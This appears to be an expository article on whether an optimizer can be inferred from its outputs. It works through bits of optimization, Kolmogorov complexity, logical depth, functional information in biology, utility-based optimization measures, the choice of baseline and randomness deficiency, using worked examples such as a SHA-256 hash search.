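# Can an optimizer be detected from its outputs alone?

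## What it means to detect an optimizer from what it made

An optimizer is a process that moves a system toward states that rank high on some ordering. Natural selection and an engineer revising a bridge design both fit this description. Detecting an optimizer from its outputs means inferring that such a process was at work from only what it left behind, whether a string of symbols, a machine or a snapshot of an environment. The problem lies between agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that tries to define goals and agents mathematically, and algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a single object by the length of the computer programs that produce it. Researchers in agent foundations have a partly practical interest in the problem. *Defining agents*, a page from the wiki of the research group Dovetail, treats detecting optimization as a way to start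 detecting agents, since successful agents are optimizers.

In *Recognizing Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a traveller who lands on an alien planet and finds a machine with large currents running through superconducting cables and dozens of gears that mesh perfectly. The traveller has no idea what the machine is for but still concludes that something designed it. Yudkowsky argues that this conclusion is justified because gears move force from one place to another, a subproblem that many different goals share, and because most randomly shaped gears would jam or fly apart. The argument assumes that the builder's goals have some regularity. If they changed at every moment, like static on a television screen, an observer could not tell the builder's work from dust on a desk.

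One reader replied that nobody can recognize design just by looking, because the judgement takes extensive knowledge of how the surroundings normally behave. That seems right, and it means that the object must be improbable if nothing aimed at it and much more probable if something did. People tend to check only the first condition. A comment on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) shows how this goes wrong. If any optimizer in the area would achieve results with a chance probability of 2^-100 or less, then a result with a chance probability of 2^-10, or 1 in 1,024, is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would rarely produce it.

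### Pattern, history and aim

Someone who says an object "looks designed" could mean that it is not random, that it has a long computational history, or that a goal-directed process made it. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

Bennett measures how much history an object has by its logical depth, which is roughly the computing time needed to produce the object from a concise description. A string of a million zeros is plainly not random, but it has almost no history in this sense because a tiny loop prints it at once, as Bennett points out in *Complexity in the Universe* (1994). An old rock also has little history. Its isotope ratios record how long ago it solidified, but a computer could simulate the aging quickly because so little happened. A fossil has much more history, since the only plausible account of it involves a long evolution.

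A long history does not show that anything was aiming at the result. The second million digits of pi look random, and the only known short programs for them are slow. The digits may well be deep, although nobody has proved it, but their depth would not lead anyone to conclude that pi has a purpose.

The inference can also fail in the other direction, because purposeful work need not be deep. A reader of *Recognizing Intelligence* compared a pile of mud, which would take a huge amount of information to copy grain by grain, with a salt crystal in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron, which a few sentences specify completely. Salt normally forms cubes, so the reader took the dodecahedron as undeniable evidence of design. "Undeniable" is too strong, but the crystal is evidence of design because of what we know about salt, regardless of how complicated the object is.

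Something made on purpose need not even have a pattern. Bennett shows that if you toss a coin for each bit of a meaningful text and flip the bit whenever the coin lands heads, the result, taken by itself, is as random as the coin tosses. Someone made the string deliberately, perhaps to hide a message, but the string alone contains no trace of that. A long history does imply a pattern, because a patternless string can always be produced quickly by copying it out. But neither a long history nor a pattern implies an aim, or is implied by one.

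### Optimizers, optimized objects and agents

A system can greatly increase a quantity without optimizing it. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) illustrates this with a bottle cap, an example that came largely from Abram Demski. Water stays in a bottle far more reliably with the cap on. If a system optimized every quantity that was much higher than it would be without the system, the cap would be an optimizer of water retention. But the cap is just a rigid object, and the optimizer was the person who designed it.

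One could rescue the definition by adding that "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap than "optimizer". Filan's other example is meant to counter this fix. A liver is hard to describe, and its owner would soon stop earning money without it, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes its owner's bank balance. Filan concludes that a good definition should refer to the algorithm a system runs, but knew of nobody who had produced one when later reviewing the post.

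*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) builds on the bottle cap example by distinguishing the purpose a system was shaped for from any goal the system itself pursues. It calls a system an "optimizer" only if the system searches internally through possibilities for ones that score high on an explicitly represented objective. On this account, most plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected, while human brains run searches of their own.

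That usage is narrower than the broad one, which covers any process that pushes a system up an ordering. Dovetail's *Optimization* contrasts a ball rolling into a valley with an agent, which is "trying" to bring about the change. An agent, then, is an optimizer that chooses its actions based on the outcomes it expects, so evolution is an optimizer but not an agent. Dovetail also acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on what optimization is, either formally or intuitively, so some disputes about detection are really about what "optimization" means.

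Signs of optimization in an object are evidence about whatever made it, but they do not show that the object itself optimizes anything. For example, a learning algorithm certainly optimized a trained neural network's weights, but the network may or may not run a search of its own.

### What outputs alone leave out

An observer who has only the object did not see it being made, cannot look inside the maker, and cannot rerun events without the maker.

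Not observing the process matters because different histories can end in the same state. Thermodynamic depth, a rival to logical depth, depends on how much dissipation occurred during an object's history. As Bennett understands it, this measure is large for an igneous rock, whose logical depth is small. Someone with only the rock cannot calculate its thermodynamic depth. Since many computations lead to any given output, Bennett concludes that intrinsic evidence can support claims about an object's origin only at some level of statistical confidence, never with certainty.

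A finished object also may not show how its maker worked inside. *Behavior versus structure*, another page from Dovetail's wiki, describes a system's behaviour as a function from observations to actions, which mathematically is just a set of input-output pairs. Two mechanisms can share every pair and still differ inside. A finished object is only one output of that function, often without the input that led to it. Hubinger and colleagues hold that being an optimizer is a property of internal structure, not of input-output behaviour. If so, outputs cannot settle whether the maker was an optimizer in their narrow sense, but they can still be evidence about whether something pushed the system toward a target, which is the broad sense. Access to the internals does not end the difficulty. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) divides the probing of AI systems for goals into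 behavioural and mechanistic approaches, and argues that the mechanistic ones also have trouble distinguishing what is goal-directed from what is not.

Finally, the observer needs a baseline, which is the probability distribution over outcomes if no optimizer were present. The object does not include this, so the observer has to supply it from background knowledge, as with the salt. Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) lists two other kinds of evidence that would help, but both require access to the optimizer itself. One is whether the process keeps reaching the same goal in other environments. The other is whether its structure includes an encoded criterion, sensors, and actuators that respond to the sensors.

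### Kolmogorov complexity and algorithmic probability

In algorithmic information theory, one measures the object itself by first writing it as a finite string of zeros and ones. This is easy for a genome, and possible for a physical state once someone has decided how finely to describe it. That decision affects the measurement. In the discussion printed with Bennett's paper, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann objected that, for short messages, absolute quantities are undefined unless one knows the describing language and the fineness of description from the beginning.

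The next ingredient is a universal machine, an idealized computer that can imitate every other. Its program begins with a description of some machine T and continues with an input for T, and the universal machine outputs whatever T would have output. Fix one such machine and call it U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x and halt:

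K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Ray Solomonoff had the idea first, in the early 1960s. It went almost unnoticed until Andrei Kolmogorov published on the subject in 1965 and cited Solomonoff's work (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023, *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*).

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) uses the example of "01" repeated a million times, a string two million bits long. The Python program print("01"*10**6) produces it and is only 17 characters long, or 136 bits at eight bits per character. For a typical record of two million coin tosses, the shortest program is essentially the instruction "print" followed by the whole record.

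Let V be another universal machine. Some fixed program of c bits makes U simulate V, so every program for V becomes a program for U that is c bits longer. The same works in reverse, so K measured on U and K measured on V differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. That constant can be large. A participant in the discussion of Bennett's paper imagined an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H". Bennett replied that a computer with the genome built in is not a simple one, and that even its complexities would differ from the usual ones only by a constant, the information content of the genome. The constants are smaller between simple machines, but Bennett still thought messages should typically be longer than a few thousand bits for logical depth to be reasonably robust. For an object of a few hundred bits, an unspecified constant of that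 size could exceed the quantity being measured.

There is also no general method for calculating K. Suppose a program could compute it. Then for any number B, one could write another program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and outputs the first whose complexity exceeds B. This second program consists of a fixed amount of code plus a specification of B, which takes about 2 log2 B bits. For large enough B, the program is less than B bits long, yet it outputs a string that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute K for every string.

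Finding a short program still proves an upper bound on K, but lower bounds are much harder to prove. Gregory Chaitin proved that any sound formal theory has a threshold such that the theory cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. To illustrate this, Bédard supposes that the standard axioms of set theory have a complexity of 5,000 bits. Almost all 6,000-bit strings would then have a complexity above 5,000 bits, but the axioms could not prove this for any of them. An investigator can therefore prove that an object has a pattern, but generally cannot prove that it has none.

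Algorithmic probability approaches the same quantity from the side of chance. Imagine, as Bennett does, a monkey typing a program for U on a keyboard with two keys. The probability that the monkey hits on one particular program of L bits is 2^-L. Adding this up over all programs that output x gives the algorithmic probability of x:

m(x) = sum of 2^-(length of p) over all p with U(p) = x

For the sum to converge, programs must mark their own end, so that no halting program is the opening stretch of another.

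The shortest program alone contributes 2^-K(x), so m(x) is at least that large. One might expect it to be far larger for some strings, since a string could have any number of programs nearly as short. If a string had three programs of length K(x) and four that were one bit longer, and no others, m(x) would be five times 2^-K(x). The coding theorem puts a limit on this: a single constant bounds the factor for all strings, which gives

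-log2 m(x) = K(x), up to a constant

The proof builds a machine that runs all programs in parallel and adds up the probability found so far for each output x. Each time the total for x reaches a new power of two, the machine assigns x a new codeword whose length is about -log2 of the total. The codewords for x use up at most m(x) of the available space, and since the m(x) add up to at most 1, the space never runs out. The last codeword assigned to x is a program for x on this machine, and its length is within two bits of -log2 m(x). U can simulate the machine by adding a fixed number of bits to each program.

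This is why a short description is evidence about where a string came from. Two million fair coin tosses would produce the repeated "01" string with probability 2^-2,000,000. A randomly typed program would produce it with probability at least 2^-136, reduced by a constant factor for translating Python into the language of U. A short computation is therefore a vastly better explanation of the string than coin tosses. But the comparison involves no goal and supports only the claim that the string is not random.

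K also does not measure how organized or designed an object is, because it is highest for noise. Only 2^(n-c) - 1 programs are shorter than n - c bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. Almost every string produced by coin tosses is therefore close to maximal complexity. An organized object of the same length scores lower because the need to function or to mean something constrains it. Even that score reflects the wrong thing in Bennett's view, because the information content of a genome measures how far the need for viability leaves the sequence undetermined, and much of it consists of "frozen accidents" that could just as well have gone another way. Reversing the scale does not help, because a string of zeros would then rank highest. One reader of *Recognizing Intelligence* wanted a measure that would rank music above both silence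 and white noise, and another suggested logical depth or sophistication. Sophistication is the length of the part of a near-shortest description that states an object's structure, leaving out the random detail.

### How the question arose

Both measures began as attempts to infer something about an object's origin. Semenov and colleagues trace the first appearance of logical depth in print to a 1977 paper by Chaitin, which quotes Bennett's thesis that the most probable explanation of organized information such as DNA is an extremely long evolution. Moshe Koppel introduced sophistication in 1988 by imagining an unknown source broadcasting a string and asking how much intelligence a listener must attribute to the source. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, explains the underlying analogy between programs that output a string x and rival explanations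 of x, in which a program that can be compressed by s bits contains s bits of ad hoc assumptions.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization by how improbable an equally good outcome would be without it, and wrote that "highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes that produce them". Some readers immediately objected that the measure left out the number of trials. In reply to a related objection, Yudkowsky said that the effort a search takes is separate from how small a target it hits.

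The LessWrong post *What is optimization power, formally?* repeated the complaint in 2014, noting that the discussion never referred to computational complexity, the well-developed theory of how much time and memory computations need. Its author was interested in the pace of AI development rather than detection, but the omission matters for detection too, because an improbable outcome may have taken one lucky step or an enormous search. Bennett had dealt with running time decades earlier, though without any notion of a target. Altair's 2023 draft addressed detection directly, using Kolmogorov complexity as the general test for a non-random cause, but the test did not involve running time.

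## Counting bits of optimization when the goal and the baseline are known

Suppose an observer does have the two things that a finished object leaves out: a ranking of the possible outcomes, and a baseline. Yudkowsky's proposal in *Measuring Optimization Power* then gives a definite number. The observer adds up the baseline probability of every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one reached, and converts the total into bits:

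bits of optimization = -log2 P(an outcome at least as good as the one reached)

When all outcomes are equally likely, bits of optimization can be calculated by counting outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives the example of a process that reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability is 2/8, which is 2 bits. Reaching the best outcome would be 3 bits, and reaching the worst would be 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each additional bit halves the probability of an outcome at least as good as the one reached.

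The number of bits can change a lot when outcomes are not equally likely. One participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines building a robot that tidies a room. The room can only be tidy or untidy, and the builder estimates a 1 in 2,048 chance that it would be tidy without the robot. A tidy room therefore counts for 11 bits, since 2^11 is 2,048. Counting the two outcomes as equally likely would give only 1 bit, so the other 10 come from the builder's estimate.

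The measure counts only improbability that is relevant to the goal. The exact position of every book in the tidy room is far less probable than 1 in 2,048, but it adds no bits because the ranking doesn't depend on the books. Yudkowsky uses the same point to reconcile optimization with the second law of thermodynamics. Forcing a switch into one of two positions requires moving a bit of entropy somewhere else, for instance by radiating a photon of waste heat. Total entropy does not fall, but someone who cares about the switch and not the photon has still gained 1 bit of optimization.

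### A string whose hash begins with 40 zeros

For most real objects, nobody knows the baseline exactly, so an example with simple arithmetic is useful. Hash functions provide one. A hash function turns any string into a scrambled string of fixed length, called its hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and changing one bit of the input changes about half of them. To find an input whose hash starts with a chosen run of bits, no published method does much better than trial and error. Bitcoin miners compete at a version of this task.

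Suppose someone tosses a coin 256 times to make a string, computes its SHA-256 hash in binary, and repeats this until a hash begins with at least 40 zeros. They hand over only the winning string. The goal ranks strings by the number of zeros at the start of their hash. The baseline is coin tossing without checking the hash, which makes all 2^256 strings equally likely. If SHA-256 scatters its outputs as evenly as its designers intended, 2^-40 of all strings qualify, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. The string therefore carries 40 bits of optimization.

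That figure has little to do with the string's length. About 2^216 different strings would have done equally well, and the search did not favor any of them. The zeros are in the hash, while the string itself looks like any other record of coin tosses.

### From the result to the number of tries

The formula doesn't measure how much work the optimizer did, so to estimate the work behind a forty-bit result, the observer has to assume something about how the search ran. The simplest assumption is that the optimizer drew N options independently from the baseline and kept the best.

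Let q be the fraction of baseline outcomes that are worse than the one kept. The chance that all N draws fall below q is q^N, so the probability density for the best draw landing exactly at q is the derivative of this:

N q^(N-1)

With q fixed at its observed value, this expression gives the likelihood of each possible N. Its logarithm is ln N + (N - 1) ln q, which stops rising where 1/N + ln q = 0. The best estimate is therefore

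N = -1 / ln q

For an outcome better than 99.9% of the baseline, ln q is -0.0010005 and N is 999.5, or about 1,000 tries. When q is close to 1, N is very nearly 2 raised to the number of bits. The hash string would therefore take about 1.1 trillion tries, or about 18 minutes at a billion hashes per second.

The estimate is rough, especially as a lower limit on the number of tries. For the outcome at q = 0.999, a search of 100 tries has about a quarter of the likelihood of a search of 1,000, because a short search can find a good outcome by luck. A search of 10,000 tries has only about 1/800 of the likelihood of a search of 1,000, because a search that long would almost certainly have found something better.

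The same formula quantifies the objection that a low chance probability is not enough to show optimization. For an outcome with a chance probability of 1 in 1,000, the likelihood is 1 under a single random draw and about 368 under the best of 1,000 draws. The outcome favours that search over chance by 368 to 1, which is strong evidence but weaker than the 1,000 to 1 that a reader might infer from the chance probability alone. Under the best of a million draws, the likelihood is below 10^-400.

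All this depends on the search having been random. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* asked about two landscapes of equal size, one with a single hill and the other with many. Reaching an equally rare point counts as the same number of bits in both, although on the single hill a search only has to keep moving uphill. Yudkowsky treated that as a difference in effort, which the measure leaves out. The tidying robot did not tidy the room by shuffling it 2,048 times. The hash string is an unusual case because random trial is close to the best method for finding it, so its bits do reflect the work required.

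### The same formula in biology

Biologists have used this measure under another name since 2003, when Jack Szostak introduced "functional information". Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, define it as

I(Ex) = -log2 F(Ex)

Here Ex is a degree of function x, such as how tightly a molecule binds to another, and F(Ex) is the fraction of all possible configurations that achieve at least that degree. This is Yudkowsky's formula with configurations ranked by their degree of function and, in the basic version, a uniform baseline. Functional information is defined only for a stated function. An RNA molecule that speeds up one reaction has functional information for that reaction and none for many others.

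Hazen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with ten-letter messages that would bring the fire brigade to roughly the right place, such as FIREONMAIN. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26^10 possible sequences would work and give the result as 36 bits, though the arithmetic gives 37.

Calculating functional information rigorously requires knowing every possible configuration and how well each one functions, and researchers rarely know both. They can list every ten-letter sequence, but nobody knows how fire departments would respond to all of them. A laboratory can test any given RNA strand, but it can't test every possible strand.

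So researchers take samples. Hazen and colleagues generated up to 10 million random programs in Avida, a software world of small self-copying programs, and recorded which tasks each could perform. Among programs of around 100 instructions, about 1 in 1,000 could carry out at least one logical or arithmetic operation, so that ability amounts to about 10 bits. But a sample of 10 million is unlikely to contain anything much rarer than 1 in 10 million, or 23 bits, so it would almost certainly miss every string whose hash begins with 40 zeros.

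Chemists can take larger samples. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Keefe and Szostak (2001) started with 6 trillion proteins, each a chain of 80 random amino acids attached to the RNA that encoded it. They selected for proteins that bind to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and found four new ATP-binding proteins. Szostak later told ASBMB Today, a magazine for biochemists, that such proteins were "on the order of one in 10^11 sequences". That is 36.5 bits, close to the score of the fire messages.

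Four out of 6 trillion would be 1 in 1.5 trillion, or 40.4 bits. The published estimate presumably allows for binders that the procedure lost along the way. The discrepancy matters little, because a tenfold error in the frequency changes the result by only 3.3 bits. Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, points out that proteins from the early rounds appear to have used the attached RNA to bind ATP. If so, proteins that can bind ATP alone are rarer than 1 in 10^11, and the true number of bits is higher.

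The chemists knew the baseline in this experiment because they made the library themselves. A protein from a living cell was not picked from such a library, and its ancestors were working proteins rather than random chains. Scoring it against random chains shows how rare its function is among them, but not how surprised we should be to find it in the cell.

A high score also does not show what did the selecting. In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) extend functional information to minerals and to the elements formed in stars. They count mere persistence as a basis for selection, and propose a law of nature that functional information increases in any system under selection for function. On their account, a mineral can gain bits because its structure is stable. That may be acceptable under the broad definition of an optimizer,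 but it means that a large number of bits is not evidence of an agent.

### Replacing the ranking with utilities

Yudkowsky's measure does not account for how much better one outcome is than another. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel find this unsatisfying because they think reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Capturing this difference requires a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number.

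Utilities have no natural zero or unit. If you double all of someone's utilities, or add 100 to each, the new numbers describe the same choices between gambles. A measure of optimization should give the same result before and after such a change.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first tried measuring each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculating what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. They rejected this because adding an outcome with zero probability can change the result. They say this can make the measure arbitrarily small, but their formula seems to behave differently. With two equally likely outcomes worth 0 and 1, reaching the better one scores 0 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth -1,000 raises the score to almost the 1 bit that Yudkowsky's measure gives. Their reason for rejecting the idea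 still holds, since an impossible outcome should make no difference.

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) takes a different approach, based on coding theory. An efficient code gives short codewords to probable states, so a state with probability P under a model gets a codeword of -log2 P bits. Wentworth chooses the model to fit the goal rather than the facts. If the goal is to have a house, the model assigns houses a high probability. A pile of lumber then takes many bits to describe, and building the house shortens the description of the world.

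Any utility function u over a finite set of states can be converted into such a model:

P(x) = 2^(a u(x)) / Z

Here a is any positive number, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The codeword for x is log2 Z - a u(x) bits long. Since log2 Z is the same for every state, minimizing the average description length also maximizes expected utility.

The equivalence is correct, but MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show that its bits are only utilities in other units. An action that raises expected utility by 3 saves 3 bits if a = 1 and 30 bits if a = 10, and the preferences don't determine which value to use. The bits also don't measure how likely the result was without the optimizer, which an observer needs to know when looking for evidence of one.

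A reader of Wentworth's post, localdeity, showed how much the two ideas can differ. In localdeity's example, a world has 2^100 possible states, and someone hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest. Localdeity noted that moving the world into the liked states only narrows it from 100 bits to 99.58, however much utility is at stake. On Yudkowsky's measure with a uniform baseline, reaching a liked state counts as 0.42 bits of optimization, which seems right for an outcome that had a 75% chance of happening anyway.

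MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then asked whether any utility-based measure could work. Their second post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), compares the baseline distribution over outcomes with the distribution that results from an action, and sets six formal conditions. The measure should:

- vary continuously with both distributions and with the utilities;
- stay the same when someone multiplies all utilities by a positive number;
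- stay the same when someone adds a constant to all of them;
- be zero when the action leaves expected utility unchanged;
- be higher for an action with higher expected utility;
- be an average over outcomes, so that a coin flip between two actions scores halfway between them.

A seventh, informal condition asks for the measure to be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it should not just repeat expected utility.

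Their Proposition 1 shows that the six formal conditions leave very little room. They hold only for measures of the form

(expected utility with the action - expected utility under the baseline) / s

where s is a positive scale that may depend on the baseline and the preferences. The proof is short. The averaging condition means that the measure must give each single outcome a score and then take the mean. Those means have to rank all actions exactly as expected utility does. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result connecting utilities with choices between gambles, this is possible only if the scores are the utilities themselves, up to a choice of zero and unit. The requirement that no change in expected utility scores zero settles the zero. Only the unit, s, remains open.

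Dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, as a reader of the first post suggested, gives a usable number, but it is still expected utility in different units. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the result only moderately strong evidence against finding anything better under these conditions, because a subtler choice of s might be interesting.

The proposition doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's measure, which fails three of its conditions, including the one about higher expected utility. If three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely under the baseline, an action that always produces the 3 scores 0.58 bits. An action that produces the 0 or the 4 with equal probability scores 0.79 bits on average, although its expected utility is 2 rather than 3.

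This is hardly a problem for detection. One commenter on *Optimisation Measures* asked why robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it should require less optimization power than taking a menial job, just because the job pays more. The reply was that one may want to credit only useful optimization. That is reasonable when judging how well someone did, but an observer trying to detect an optimizer needs to know how unlikely the result was to happen by chance.

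Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging condition instead. He would measure the optimization in an action as the smallest change to the baseline that would achieve at least the same expected utility. An action that changes the world drastically for a small gain would therefore score no higher than the smallest change that would have been enough. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure the size of a change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They subtract a matching term for actions that make things worse, and prove that the result meets the other five formal conditions.

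The divergence is not symmetric, so its direction changes the scores in the hash example. In the direction they use, a process that is certain to produce 40 zeros gets an infinite score, while one that succeeds half the time gets about 1 bit. In the opposite direction, the scores are 40 bits and 19 bits. The 40 agrees with Yudkowsky's measure, but the 19 falls short of the 20 required by the averaging condition, which Garrabrant gives up. That is a serious loss for an observer who has only a finished object, because the object is a single outcome and a measure needs the averaging condition to give each outcome its own score.

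In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair argues against starting from a utility-based measure, because utilities are needed only when an agent has to choose between gambles. Someone who ranks five outcomes from A (worst) to E (best) cannot decide between a 70% chance of D with a 30% chance of B, and a 60% chance of E with a 40% chance of A, without knowing how much better E is than D. Natural selection optimizes without making such choices, so a ranking is enough for an observer looking for optimizers in general, whether or not they are agents.

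### Whose baseline?

A measure that doesn't use utilities still needs a baseline, and some researchers doubt that a number based on anyone's probabilities can describe the world. In the same discussion, Garrett Baker objected that people who write an optimization algorithm know where it will end up. Since the result doesn't surprise them, their program would seem to stop being an optimizer by this measure. We wouldn't accept a definition of "atom" under which things stopped being atoms once we understood them.

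This objection rests on confusing the baseline with the chance that the optimizer succeeds. Knowing how the optimizer works changes only that chance. Even if the builder of the tidying robot is certain it will succeed, the tidy room still counts for 11 bits. If the builder learns that the room would have been tidy only 1 time in 4,096 without the robot, the score rises to 12 bits.

Another participant raised the harder problem of choosing a baseline. If the observer treats all possible states of the world as equally likely, getting a taco counts for the same number of bits in Berkeley as in a desert, though it is much harder in the desert. A baseline that accounts for location would correct this, but the observer would then have to know how likely a taco is to turn up in a desert when nobody is trying to get one. The participant called working out such a distribution "the entire problem,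 basically".

Counting every outcome equally is not a neutral fallback either. One commenter imagined a list of outcomes with one entry in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break, each in a different way. Anything that prefers unbroken laws would then look like an extremely powerful optimizer while doing nothing.

One reply was that a controlled comparison can supply the baseline, by setting up the same messy room with and without the robot and recording what happens. The baseline is then a frequency that other people can check. But confirming a chance of 1 in 2,048 would take many thousands of rooms without the robot, and an observer who has only the finished room can't run even one. Even to imagine the comparison, the observer has to remove the suspected optimizer and leave everything else in place. It is obvious what to remove when the optimizer is a robot,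 but with an unfamiliar object that may be what the observer is trying to find out.

People also tend to build their own abilities into the baseline without noticing. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky observes that a solution obvious to a human seems probable and so earns little credit, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would hardly ever find it. Similarly, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue may regard writing the program as a single feat and its wins as expected, but each win would earn credit against a baseline of random moves.

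Once the baseline is fixed, the amount of optimization is an objective fact. The fraction of random proteins that bind ATP, for example, doesn't depend on who counts them. But choosing a baseline means choosing which question to answer. The same hash string has 40 bits of optimization relative to coin tosses and none relative to the output of a machine that produces only such strings, and both figures are correct.

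The observer also can't infer the ranking from the string, because nothing in its 256 bits indicates that the ranking involves SHA-256 or zeros. If the observer ranks strings by how many ones they contain, a string with 128 ones scores about 1 bit, as an ordinary run of coin tosses would. If the observer can choose the ranking after seeing the string, they can rank that string first and give it all 256 bits, as they could with any other string.

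## Testing for pattern when the goal is unknown

In *Draft*, Altair describes the problem of rankings chosen after the fact as a paradox about systems that change over time. Some ordering puts whatever state a system ends up in at the top, so every trajectory looks like strong optimization toward its final state. In a continuous system, the formula gives infinitely many bits, because any single state has a baseline probability of zero. *Defining optimization*, from Dovetail's wiki, lists such "trivial optimization targets" among the difficult cases for a definition, and compares them with the argument that some utility function fits any sequence of choices. Dovetail doesn't regard the paradox as a serious threat, but thinks a good definition must resolve it.

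### Twenty heads in a row

Altair takes the answer from probability theory. A fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row with probability 2^-20, or about 1 in a million, and any other particular sequence of 20 tosses is equally likely. *The Ghost of Statistics Past*, an essay on statistical testing, gives the example THHTHHHTTTHHTHTHHTHH. Most people would not doubt the coin after seeing that sequence, but they would after seeing 20 heads.

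People react differently because they have a good alternative explanation for only one of the two. Altair gives a coin that always lands heads a prior probability of 1 in 10,000. Such a coin is certain to produce 20 heads, and the prior probability of a fair coin is close to 1, so after the tosses the odds against the fair coin are about

(1/10,000 × 1) / (1 × 1/1,048,576) = 105 to 1

Someone could also have rigged the coin to produce exactly the mixed sequence. But there are 1,048,576 such rigged coins, one for each sequence, and before the tosses there was no reason to favor this one. If they split a total prior of 1 in 10,000 equally, the probability that someone rigged the coin is still 1 in 10,000 after the tosses, because the perfect fit of one rigged coin exactly offsets its small share of the prior.

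An optimizer aimed at the exact state that occurred is like that rigged coin. It explains the state perfectly, but an optimizer aimed at any other state would have explained that state equally well, and the prior probability has to be divided among all of these hypotheses. The hypothesis becomes convincing only if the observer had some reason to consider that target in advance.

To decide which targets should get a reasonable prior, Altair uses the weighting behind algorithmic probability, in which shorter programs count for more. Any state with low Kolmogorov complexity therefore has a non-random explanation with a decent prior. This includes patterns that nobody would notice by eye, such as a run of coin tosses that matches the binary digits of pi.

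### Randomness deficiency

The exact version of this test uses a quantity called randomness deficiency. For a string x and a baseline P,

deficiency of x = -log2 P(x) - K(x given P)

The first term is the number of bits x takes in a code designed for the baseline. For fair coin tosses, this is the length of x. The second term is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given P. The deficiency is therefore the number of bits this program saves over the baseline code.

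Altair's calculation has this form. A prior of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a description of 13.3 bits, which leaves a saving of 6.7 bits out of 20, and 2^6.7 is about 105. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) describes deficiency in the same way, as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio that compares the baseline with a "universal" alternative, which gives each string the weight 2^-K.

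A large deficiency is strong evidence against the baseline because the baseline rarely produces one:

P(deficiency of a bits or more) ≤ 2^-a

To prove this, take all the strings whose deficiency is at least a. Rearranging the definition shows that each of them satisfies

P(x) ≤ 2^-a × 2^-K(x given P)

Because programs mark their own end, the terms 2^-K(x given P) add up to at most 1 over all strings. Adding up both sides of the inequality over these strings therefore gives a total probability of at most 2^-a.

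The bound holds for all computable patterns at once. Someone who runs 1,000 statistical tests on a string should expect a few striking results by luck. Deficiency accounts for this because specifying which of the 1,000 tests the string fails takes about 10 bits, and those bits count toward the length of the description.

A program that prints the first million binary digits of pi fits in about 200 characters, or 1,600 bits, so the deficiency of those digits relative to coin tossing is at least 998,000 bits, apart from a constant that depends on the choice of machine. Neither counting the ones nor running an ordinary file compressor would reveal anything unusual. An observer who knows the program can be sure that the deficiency is large, but failing to find such a program doesn't show that none exists.

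### What the test finds in the hash string

The 256-bit string whose hash begins with 40 zeros is a harder case. An observer who thinks of SHA-256 can describe it as "number j on the list of 256-bit strings whose hashes begin with 40 zeros". The list has about 2^216 entries, so specifying j takes about 216 bits. The deficiency is therefore about 40 bits, the same as the number of bits of optimization.

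An observer who has never heard of SHA-256 has to include its definition in the description. If that takes 4,000 bits, the whole description is 4,216 bits long, much longer than a copy of the string. For this observer the deficiency is almost certainly close to zero.

Which figure applies depends on what the observer may take as given. In Ebtekar and Hutter's interpretation, deficiency measures how implausible the baseline is, given information available before the sampling. SHA-256 was a published standard before anyone made the string, so an observer can fairly take it as given. Anyone can invent a hash function afterwards that turns this string into 256 zeros, but its definition would have to contain the string, so the observer can't fairly take that function as given.

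More strings from the same source would help the second observer. Each string saves 40 bits, and the description has to define SHA-256 only once. With 100 strings, the savings would just equal the length of the definition, and with 200 the deficiency would be about 4,000 bits. In practice, the observer would have to reinvent SHA-256 from its inputs to find that description.

The same reasoning gives a general relation between deficiency and bits of optimization:

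deficiency ≥ bits of optimization - K(goal given P) - constant

Here "goal" means the ranking of outcomes together with the level that the actual outcome reached. Someone who knows the goal can restrict the baseline distribution to outcomes at least that good. If those outcomes have a total baseline probability of 2^-b, the restriction multiplies the probability of each one by 2^b and shortens its codeword by b bits. The full description consists of this shorter codeword and a description of the goal.

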